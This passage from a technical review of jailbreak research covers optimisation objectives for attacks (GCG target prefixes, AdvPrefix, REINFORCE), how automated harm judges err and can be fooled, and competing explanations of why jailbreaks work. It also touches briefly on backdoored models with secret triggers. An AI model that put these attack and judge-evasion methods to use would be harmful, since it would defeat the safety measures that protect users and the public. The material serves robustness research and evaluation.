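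Most attackers therefore choose a target prefix t, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and maximise Pr(t | x′). This takes very little computation because the model doesn't have to generate anything. It processes the prompt and the target together and outputs the probability of every target token in one forward pass. One backward pass then gives the gradient. Even tiny probabilities can guide the search, since a prompt that gives the target a probability of one in a million is better than one that gives it one in a billion.

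The substitute often worked because models tended to continue as they began. The probability of harm splits into two parts:

P(harm | x′) = Pr(t | x′) · P(harm | x′, t) + Pr(not t | x′) · P(harm | x′, not t).

If a model almost always finishes an answer it has started, P(harm | x′, t) is close to 1, and making the target more likely makes harm more likely. Older models behaved roughly like this. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG token search with the usual target on 200 requests. It succeeded on 86% against Vicuna 7B but only 35% against the newer Llama 3 8B.

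### Agreement without an answer

The formula also shows that the substitute can fail, because a search that raises only Pr(t | x′) ignores the text after the target. In an example from Geisler and colleagues, GCG found a suffix that gave the target a probability of over 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, an open model from Google, but the model finished its reply harmlessly.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They ran GCG with the usual target on 50 very harmful requests against four open models and labelled 800 replies by hand. They called a reply incomplete if it repeated the target and then stopped or refused, and unfaithful if it drifted into something else. For example, one request about planting a bomb got gardening advice. The table gives the results for 20-token suffixes. A judge that the researchers built afterwards scored these results, and it agreed with their hand labels 91.8%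 of the time.

| Model | Harmful | Refused outright | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |

The four success rates are similar, but the models failed to help in different ways. When they did not refuse outright, Llama 2's replies were harmful about 47% of the time and Gemma 2's only about 12%.

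A better search would not have solved this. The researchers began the models' replies with the target phrase, which has the same effect as a search that reaches zero loss, and let the models continue. The outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate hardly rose because so many replies were still incomplete or unfaithful. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on Vicuna 13B in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*. Attacks with a high loss on the target usually failed, but a low loss did not separate successes from failures.

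Geisler and colleagues describe the problem with a term from research on image defences. They call an attack loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser may find a prompt that doesn't work. The problem doesn't arise when producing the phrase is itself the goal, as in the Purple Problem or the tests in which an injection had to produce the word "Hacked".

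### Wording that the model rarely uses

A target phrase can also be too specific. Suppose one prompt gives the target a probability of 1%, but makes the model begin with "Here is" half of the time, and 80% of those replies are harmful. Its chance of a harmful reply is at least 40%. A second prompt produces the target 60% of the time, but only 5% of those replies are harmful, so they add just 3% to its chance of a harmful reply. A search that maximizes the target's probability would select the second prompt.

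This can happen because models tend to start their answers with particular words. Llama 3 typically starts with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened the target from "Sure, here is" to "Here is" and ran GCG again on Llama 3, the search reached lower losses, and the success rate stayed the same or rose slightly.

Their full method, AdvPrefix, chooses a target for each model and request:

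1. Models without safety training write many possible openings, steered towards wording that the target model finds natural.
2. The researchers write each opening into the target model's reply, let the model finish it 25 times, and have a judge count the harmful results.
3. They also compute how likely the model is to produce the opening before any attack.
4. They choose one or several openings that do well on both measures.

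A longer opening makes the model more likely to go on to answer but is harder to elicit, so the two measures often conflict. When there are several target openings, the search maximises their combined probability.

Changing only the target phrase raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 14% to 80% when GCG generated the whole prompt, which was 40 tokens long. When it added a suffix to the original request instead, the rate rose from 13% to 55% with 20 tokens and from 16% to 70% with 40. On Gemma 2, the whole-prompt attack's success rate rose from 7% to 51%. The researchers used their own judge both to choose the new targets and to score the attacks, which could have favoured their method. But when three other judges scored the attacks, the success rate on Llama 3 was 82% to 84% with the new targets and 15% to 38% with the old one.

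The suffix results also show that a stronger search helps more when the target is better. On Llama 3, doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens barely helped with the old target but added 15 points with a single better one.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained newer models to avoid the familiar target phrase or to correct themselves after producing it. If so, the standard attack had become a poor test partly because its wide use led developers to train against it, while other openings still worked.

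### Searching for harm directly

Geisler and colleagues go further and do without a fixed target. Let r(y) be a judge's score for a reply, between 0 and 1. The attacker maximises the average score,

J(x′) = Σ Pr(y | x′) · r(y), summed over all replies y.

If r(y) is the true probability that y is harmful, J is exactly the probability of a harmful reply. The sum is still far too large to compute, but its gradient can be rewritten. The derivative of log Pr is the derivative of Pr divided by Pr, so

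∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇Pr(y | x′) = Σ Pr(y | x′) · r(y) · ∇log Pr(y | x′).

The last expression is an average over replies drawn from the model. The attacker can therefore draw K replies, have the judge score them, and use

(1/K) Σ r(yᵢ) · ∇log Pr(yᵢ | x′).

This estimate is called REINFORCE, after a method from reinforcement learning. It needs only the judge's score for each reply, not the judge's gradient. To reduce noise, the researchers subtract from each score the average score of the other replies. If four replies score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get about −0.27 each. The search then makes the first reply more likely and the others less likely. Optimizing toward the usual target prefix is the special case in which the only "reply" is the target itself, with a score of 1.

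At the start of an attack, a well-trained model gives no harmful replies, so the pure estimate gives the search little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore mix up to four texts at each step: the old target, the model's most likely reply, one random reply and a harmful reply from earlier in the search, if there is one. This makes the estimate biased, so the method only approximates the true goal. On Llama 3, reusing the model's own harmful replies raised the success rate from about 35% to 56%, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73%.

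The table shows the share of the 200 requests on which GCG succeeded.

| Model | Usual target | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defence called circuit breakers | 2% | 23% |

The paper's summary reports a rise from 2% to 50% against the defence. The 50% comes from a test that was easier for the attacker, which included only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model and started the search from the harmful replies found there. The rise from 2% to 23% is still large, and anyone who had tested the defence only with the usual target would have thought it nearly perfect.

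Each step of the new search took about nine times as long on average, mostly because it had to process longer replies. But the method still usually achieved more in the same time on Llama 3. The researchers also tried replacing the gradient with random token swaps and using the REINFORCE score only to choose among them. This beat ordinary GCG, which uses gradients but a poorer objective, by a wide margin.

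A low success rate can therefore reflect the attacker's objective rather than the model's robustness. The 14% and 80% rates for Llama 3 come from the same weights and search algorithm. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that weak optimisers can make a model look robust, and a weak objective can do so even when the optimiser works perfectly.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a line of reasoning before their final answer, which makes a target phrase less useful. The first words of the output now belong to the reasoning, and the model may still decide to refuse. If z is the reasoning and a is the opening of the final answer, then

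Pr(a | x′) = Σ Pr(z | x′) · Pr(a | x′, z), summed over every possible z.

For reasoning models, even the probability that an answer opens with a fixed target phrase is a sum that nobody can compute, so the phrase loses its main advantage as a stand-in for harm. *Three Minds, One Legend* (May 2025) states that conventional jailbreaks do not easily transfer to these models.

Attackers have changed their objectives in response. One search in *Strong but Brittle* (2025) targets the start of the final answer, after the point where the reasoning would normally end. The attack in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) has no target phrase and is guided by whether the model refuses and how long it reasons. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes a search that draws new targets each round from the model's own replies, choosing those that score well for harm, usefulness and other qualities. The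 calculation still takes little compute, but the target adapts to the model's replies. A failed search for "Sure, here is" is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a reasoning model than it was for Llama 3.

### From refusal phrases to judges

Early automatic scoring of attacks often looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the model's reply and counted every reply without one as a success. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) point out in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that this checks for refusal, not for harmful information. This scoring would count the gardening advice as a successful attack. It can also miss real successes, since Geisler and colleagues saw models refuse in the first sentence and then answer.

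Most researchers now use language models as judges. Some of these judges are classifiers fine-tuned for the task, such as HarmBench's. Others are ordinary chat models with written grading instructions. StrongREJECT, which exists in both forms, scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it is.

How researchers combine these scores also affects the result. Angell, Brinkmann and He drew ten replies to each prompt and computed both the mean score, which measures how reliably the prompt works, and the maximum, which indicates what an attacker could get by retrying.

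### How often judges are wrong

On 800 replies that Zhu and colleagues had labelled by hand, existing judges overestimated the success rate of attacks, most of all on Gemma 2, where they put it at nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. If they caught every harmful reply, they must also have flagged about a third of the harmless ones. The false alarms came from incomplete and unfaithful replies, which sound compliant but give no help. The judges never flagged outright refusals as harmful.

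The researchers attribute this to developers having built the judges with replies from older models, which mostly either refused or complied. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 93.5% of Llama 2's replies but only 76.0% of Gemma 2's. The two stand-ins can therefore fail together, because a search for an agreeable opening produces many replies that only sound harmful, and these are the hardest for judges to classify.

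Other judges make the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority vote of three people on 596 replies. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
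|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a chat model | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The measured success rate for the same replies thus ranges from 3% to 53%. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do much better. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers assembled this dataset to validate it.

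Gao suggests correcting a reported rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This works if researchers measure precision on replies from the same attack and model, and if the judge misses little. It can go badly wrong otherwise, because precision falls when real successes are rare. In Gao's data, the classifier flagged about 16% of harmless replies. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 10%, it would report 24%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 20%, still twice the truth. A better correction uses the recall q and the false alarm rate f:

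true rate = (reported rate − f) / (q − f).

In the example, (0.241 − 0.159) / (0.974 − 0.159) gives the correct 10%. But this formula assumes that q and f stay the same across tests.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) present strong evidence that automated judges don't reliably identify harmful replies. They collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. When half of the replies in the data were harmful, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack, model and topic.

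This result applies only to difficult replies. To save work, the researchers labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. But success rates depend heavily on difficult replies, especially when an attack makes thousands of attempts and keeps the one a judge scores highest. Rare false alarms then add up just as rare successes do. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues found that Best-of-N, which repeatedly makes random changes to a prompt, benefited from judge errors more than most attacks.

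### Attacks on judges, and shared mistakes

Someone can also fool a judge deliberately. Gao took harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, such as a friendly introduction or a fictional frame, without altering the harmful part. At least one of four additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases for the chat models, and in 3.4% for the classifier. A single sentence of refusal at the start changed the verdict in 39% to 88% of cases for the chat models. Two people checked 80 of the replies that had fooled a judge, and all 80 were still harmful, though the refusal sentence had misled one of the two people twice.

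The classifier was weaker against an attacker who had its weights. A short GCG search for a suffix changed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies it had confidently flagged. This attacker has the same advantage as an image attacker, because a judge that answers yes or no is a classifier, and the attacker can optimise its verdict directly.

These attacks make a judge classify harmful text as harmless. They would help a criminal if a company used the judge as a filter, but would make a jailbreak researcher's attack look worse. A researcher's search instead scores higher when the judge calls a harmless reply harmful. REINFORCE carries this risk because it optimizes the judge's score. In the GCG experiments, Geisler and colleagues used the same HarmBench classifier to guide the search and to score the results. They looked at random examples and saw no systematic problem.

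In a second set of experiments, they used projected gradient descent on a continuous version of the prompt, with one HarmBench judge guiding the attack and another scoring the results. REINFORCE still raised the success rate from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2. The gains therefore don't come entirely from exploiting one judge, although two judges from the same project may share some mistakes.

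A defence can also benefit from sharing the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful replies and a filter blocks 90 of them, so the attack's true success rate is 10%. If the judge misses a tenth of harmful replies independently of the filter, it will flag nine of the ten that got through. If it makes the same mistakes as the filter, it will flag none, and the defence will seem perfect. Kim and colleagues showed the extreme case by using a benchmark's own toxicity scorer as a filter, which reduced measured toxicity to zero. Defences trained on a judge's verdicts, or on the same examples as the judge, can have a milder form of this problem. Researchers can check for it by having people read a sample of the replies the judge marked harmless.

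### Whether the answers are any use

Even a perfect judge of compliance would not show whether a reply helps a wrongdoer. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people labelled a reply harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail or its code would not run.

Checking dangerous instructions requires expertise and can itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this by using questions with known, harmless answers. They made models refuse school mathematics or biology through standing instructions or fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded sums so that they seemed dangerous, for instance by counting bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. If a model answers a share B of questions correctly without any restriction, and a share J of those that it answers under a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax is

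(B − J) / B.

On Llama 3.1 70B, the jailbreak tax, or drop in accuracy, ranged from almost nothing to over 90% on school mathematics. Attacks in which another model rewords the prompt, such as PAIR, reduced accuracy the most, while many-shot jailbreaking and fine-tuning reduced it little. Refusal training did not cause the drop, since telling the model to ignore the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell by up to 26% under attacks that got past its refusals over 99% of the time.

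An attack's success rate did not predict its tax, so the two measures can rank attacks differently. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solves 94% of the school problems. An attack that always gets an answer but has a tax of 91% would yield about 8% correct answers, while one that gets an answer only a fifth of the time but does not reduce accuracy would yield 19%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. A year later, an Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite for Claude. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of harmless biology questions, trying ten ways of asking for each answer and keeping the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to think, lost 7.7%.

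The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and the weaker Claude models often could not decode it. A stronger model can recover the full question from a code, but not a detail that a rewording has removed. The Claude study covers only one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters.

The strongest attack in the study puts a machine-generated string before the question and leaves the question unchanged. Between 92% and 100% of its queries evaded the filters, depending on the model, and it lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Strings that were better at evading the filter did not make the answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that a jailbroken model will be much less capable.

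Jailbreaks still reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. Averaged over the Claude models, they reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed mainly recall. In a preliminary test with a longer agentic task, the reduction was 40%. An accumulation of small errors could explain this. If each of 20 steps is right 99% of the time, the whole plan is right 82% of the time, but at 95% per step it is right only 36% of the time. A user without expertise may not notice which step is wrong.

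An accurate answer may also not help someone who could have found it elsewhere. Zhu, Amos and colleagues reported in 2024 that their improved targets made replies more detailed and realistic. Their attack had an 80% success rate on Llama 3, but they said none of the replies contained materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

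## Are jailbreaks adversarial examples or failures of training?

A model may refuse a plain request but answer the same request when it is encoded, followed by a suffix, or placed inside a story. Some researchers attribute this to sensitivities that large networks learn from their data, which is also how they explain image attacks. Others blame safety training, which may cover too few situations, conflict with the training to be helpful, or reward the wrong replies. These explanations lead to different predictions about whether larger models, clearer rules or training on attacks will help prevent jailbreaks.

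### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image attacks exploit patterns that help a classifier predict the correct label. They define a feature as any function f that maps an image x to a number. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image, and non-robust if it does not.

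Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using two numbers for each picture. The first measures the ears, and is +1 for 90% of cats and −1 for the rest, with the signs reversed for dogs. The second measures a faint texture, and is +0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the texture, because it is always right. But an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.02 can flip the sign of the texture number in every picture, while hardly changing the ear number. A classifier that used only the ear number would be right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

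To find out whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 into a training set whose labels all look wrong to a person:

1. Take a picture and give it a new label by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
2. Alter the picture slightly, so that an ordinary classifier labels it "deer".
3. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

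The new classifier got 43.7% of the test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from what people see, it would have labeled every cat in the test as a deer. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, it got 63.3% right. The small changes must therefore carry information that ordinary pictures of deer also contain.

Non-robust features can also explain transfer, where an attack made for one model works on another. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same features, so a change that flips one of those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the altered pictures. Attacks made for the original classifier most often fooled the kinds that learned the most from these pictures.

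### Attacks that exploit one model's quirks

Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. To identify these bugs, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting points. An attack is a bug if the altered picture hardly changes the copies' average output. If the picture changes that output about as much as a real change of class would, the attack has altered a feature that the copies share.

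Bugs made up a smaller share of successful attacks as the attacker's limit rose. By the loosest of three cut-offs, their share was 64.3% at a limit of 1/255 per colour value, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the limit most researchers use. Non-robust features therefore seem to account for nearly all successful attacks at 8/255. The measure would also count as a non-robust feature any weakness that all the copies share because of their common design. But when Crawford and colleagues trained a new classifier on attacks chosen to fool only one copy, it learned nothing useful. It got 7.8% of test pictures right, while a classifier trained on ordinary attacks got 33.4% right.

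The same study weakens another claim from 2019, that ordinary training produces a robust classifier if the training images contain only robust features. A classifier trained this way had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against perturbations of up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where a classifier trained on adversarial examples reached 61.6%.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest a rival theory, that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the cosine between two directions is 0.3, moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second, and an attacker can combine many such side effects. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)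 presents evidence that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Much of the support for the theory comes from toy networks.

If jailbreaks work this way, they push a model along directions it uses for ordinary purposes until it stops refusing. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found some support for this idea, since suffixes optimised only to produce a harmless style of answer could also weaken refusals.

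### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that concern safety training itself. One is competing objectives, in which a prompt sets a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, a user can ask the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model has been trained to follow harmless-looking instructions like this one, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after such an opening. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a simple greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

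Mismatched generalisation means a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, including Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Large models learned to follow instructions written in Base64, but their safety training probably included no examples of refusing harmful requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They tested the attacks on 32 requests based on the developers' own safety tests, and the best attacks on 317 more requests that GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked plainly. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 in the first set. They did not look at the larger set until they had collected the data, so they could not have fitted the attacks to it.

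This shows that the two ideas are useful for designing attacks. It is weaker evidence that they explain attacks found in other ways, because almost any jailbreak fits one of them. An optimised suffix is unlike anything in the safety data, which suggests mismatched generalisation, but it also makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which suggests competing objectives. *SpecCloak* (2026) cites a study by Deng and colleagues that provides some evidence for competing objectives. It found that parts of a model that promote continuing the text compete with parts that promote safety.

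*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tests mismatched generalisation on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers combined three familiar techniques: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The success rate rose from 14.3% with the table alone to 71.4% with all three. They conclude that safety training had prepared the model for each technique but not for the combination.

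The evidence for this is thin. The test had 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, and the two rates correspond to success in one and five of the seven categories. The table and the self-rating together did as well as all three techniques, so adding the expert role to them did not raise the success rate. Shida and colleagues also suggest that the extra tasks left the model with too little capacity to reason about safety. That would be a different cause from a gap in the training data, and the success rates are consistent with either.

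### A misspecified reward

Xie and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to faults in the reward function used in training. A reward is misspecified for a prompt x if it scores a harmful reply y⁻ above a better reply y⁺. This can happen because the people who compared replies made mistakes, or because the reward gives wrong scores for kinds of prompt that the comparisons did not cover. The second cause is close to mismatched generalisation.

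Outsiders usually cannot see the reward that a developer used, so Xie and colleagues infer one from how training changed the model. If π₀ gives a reply's probability before training and π its probability afterwards, the reply's implicit reward is log(π/π₀). The gap between the two replies is

log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ).

Suppose training raises the probability of refusing a plain request from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.01. The gap is about 6.1. Now suppose that when the request has a suffix, the same training lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.1 to 0.05 and raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.6. The gap is then about −0.9, and Xie and colleagues would call the reward misspecified for the request with the suffix.

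They checked the measure on five models that had been trained to misbehave after a secret trigger. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger and nearly 99% of prompts with the correct trigger. The measure therefore detects prompts on which training has failed. It uses only the model's own probabilities, so a negative gap shows that training favoured the harmful reply, but not why. A developer could learn more by running the actual reward function on the jailbreak prompt and both replies. If the refusal scored higher, the reward was right and the model had failed to learn it.

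### Three kinds of jailbreak compared

The explanations are easier to judge on particular kinds of attack.

| | Unreadable suffix | Unusual encoding | Persuasive story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it fool a person? | No | No, once decoded | Possibly, about the purpose |
| Would more safety data help? | Against known suffixes, much less against new ones | For the encodings it covers; unclear for others | Probably, but honest users may get more refusals |
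| Does it transfer? | Unevenly | To models that can decode it | Between all the models in one study |

A person who read a harmful request followed by a nonsense suffix would ignore the suffix. In this respect, the attack is like a small change to a picture that affects the network's output but not how people interpret the picture.

Researchers have begun to find out how nonsense suffixes affect a model. They average the model's activations over harmful prompts, subtract the average over harmless ones, and call the result the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) used the GCG token search to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models,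 then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. The suffixes that worked on new requests were mainly those that pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success.

Suffixes made on different models also resemble each other more than they resemble random text. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, and measured how much the most active features of two texts overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.36 between suffixes from different models and 0.09 between suffixes and random text.

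More safety data has a limited effect on this kind of attack, since in the Purple Problem a new search still found suffixes that worked against models trained on earlier ones. Suffixes also transfer unevenly between models. In 2023, attackers who could try several GCG suffixes made on open models succeeded on 87% of requests against GPT-3.5, 47% against GPT-4 and 2% against Claude 2. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2.

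All this fits the adversarial-example account well. But safety training shaped the refusals that the suffix suppresses, so a model whose refusals depended less on one direction might be harder to attack.

Encoding a request in Base64 does not deceive anyone who can decode it, because the decoded text is the original request. Wei and colleagues treat such encoding as the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. The online post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks* instead groups encodings with optimised suffixes as "cognition attacks", which recombine a model's generally useful abilities in harmful ways.

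If jailbreaks come from a gap in the safety data, training a model to refuse requests in some encodings should eventually make it refuse them in others. If they are adversarial examples, the developer would have to teach refusals again for each encoding and could never finish, because an attacker can always invent another. Researchers could settle this by leaving some encodings out of the safety data and testing the model on those.

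Missing data may not be the whole explanation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models translated a cipher accurately but reasoned worse when they had to write their reasoning in it. If judging harm requires similar reasoning, models may also judge harm less well in a cipher.

Jailbreaks that encode the request can transfer between models even if the models share no non-robust features. They should work on every model that can read the code and has not learned to refuse requests written in it. A model too weak to decode the request is safe from the attack.

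A person might well believe a user who claims to be a security analyst, and can't easily check the claim in a chat. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put undisguised harmful requests into four fictional settings: academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical research. Across two benchmarks, four open models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% of those in a fictional setting. For three of the models, part of the drop may come from a short system prompt that accompanied only the plain requests.

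Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a matching harmless request for each harmful one and compared the models' activations for the two. Where the model read the request, the story preserved 75% to 80% of the usual difference between harmful and harmless, measured along its original direction. Just before the reply began, only 9% to 14% remained, or 26% to 30% when the model refused despite the story. The activations for harmful and harmless requests thus still differed, but the difference had less influence on the reply.

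This counts against the simplest version of mismatched generalisation, in which a model fails to detect that a disguised request is harmful. Competing objectives fits better, because the scenario comes with instructions about the role and the form of the answer. Combining the scenario with the instructions raised harmful compliance by an average of 38.4 percentage points over the instructions alone and 53.7 points over the scenario alone.

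Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by editing the activations just before the reply, which shows that these activations influence the outcome. But one edit also raised refusals of the matching harmless prompts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. More safety data could have a similar side effect, because real analysts and historians describe their work in much the same words. The stories transferred between models although nobody had optimised them for a particular one, presumably because all four models understand ordinary English and have learned to play roles.

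### Transfer and shared representations

All three kinds of attack can transfer, so transfer alone does not show that jailbreaks are adversarial examples. Knowing which pairs of models share attacks is more informative. Angell, Brinkmann and He studied this in 2025 with 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the mean judge score over ten replies.

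They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. They compared this similarity with how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

Across the 380 pairs of models, prediction generally improved with similarity. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

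Angell, Brinkmann and He then made models more similar on purpose. They trained a student model on a teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. The training data included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. In one of the three student-teacher pairs they tested, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after this training, as did new suffixes optimised on the student.

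The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just safety training that fails to generalise. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary behaviour and vulnerability are connected, but it does not establish that conclusion. A student that imitates a teacher's harmless replies may also learn how the teacher follows instructions, handles roles and reads odd formats. If safety training has similar gaps in both models, mismatched generalisation would then also predict more transfer. Training the student on a third model's replies would be a useful control because it would show how much of the increase in transfer depends on resembling the target.

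*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that similar models do not share every weakness. It considers two networks that give the same output for every input but whose internal activations are rotated relative to each other. An attack on the input transfers perfectly because the outputs are identical, but an attack made directly on the first network's activations points in an essentially random direction in the second. With 4,096 dimensions, the activation attack would keep about 1% of its effect on average.

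Experimental results are consistent with this. When Gupta and colleagues optimised continuous vectors to jailbreak one language model, the vectors mostly failed on other models with the same number of dimensions. Text suffixes made on two models that accept images had success rates from 0% to 100% on other such models. These findings are compatible with the result of Angell, Brinkmann and He because their measure compares which prompts lie close together and ignores rotations. A text jailbreak can therefore exploit something two models share even if the matching directions inside them differ.

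### One word for several failures

The differences between the cases suggest that "jailbreak" names a result that attackers can reach in several ways. *HARC* (2026) reports that a role-play prompt weakened models' internal signal for refusal but not their signal for harmfulness. PAIR's rewording made the request register as harmless while the refusal signal stayed active. An attack that disguises the request as computer code weakened both. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) also describes jailbreak robustness as a problem with several mechanisms.

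The post that calls suffixes and encodings cognition attacks contrasts them with generalisation attacks, where training never settled what the model should do, such as when a user says that someone will kill them unless they build a bomb. The post predicts that more ordinary training data will steadily reduce generalisation attacks but may not reduce cognition attacks. Rewording or filtering prompts should help with many cognition attacks but not with generalisation attacks, because rewording leaves the user's story the same. These predictions are useful because they could hold for one group and fail for the other. The disagreement about Base64 shows that it can be hard to decide which group an attack belongs to.

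If answering a forbidden request counts as an error, every jailbreak is an adversarial example under a broad enough definition, even a polite lie. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to trigger a model's errors and treats jailbreaking as their form in language models. Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 definition has the same effect. Wei and colleagues instead distinguish jailbreaks, which bring out an ability the model has, from image attacks, which cause a mistake. The broad definition is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that all jailbreaks have the same cause as image attacks or need the same defence.

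### Scale, specification and robustness training

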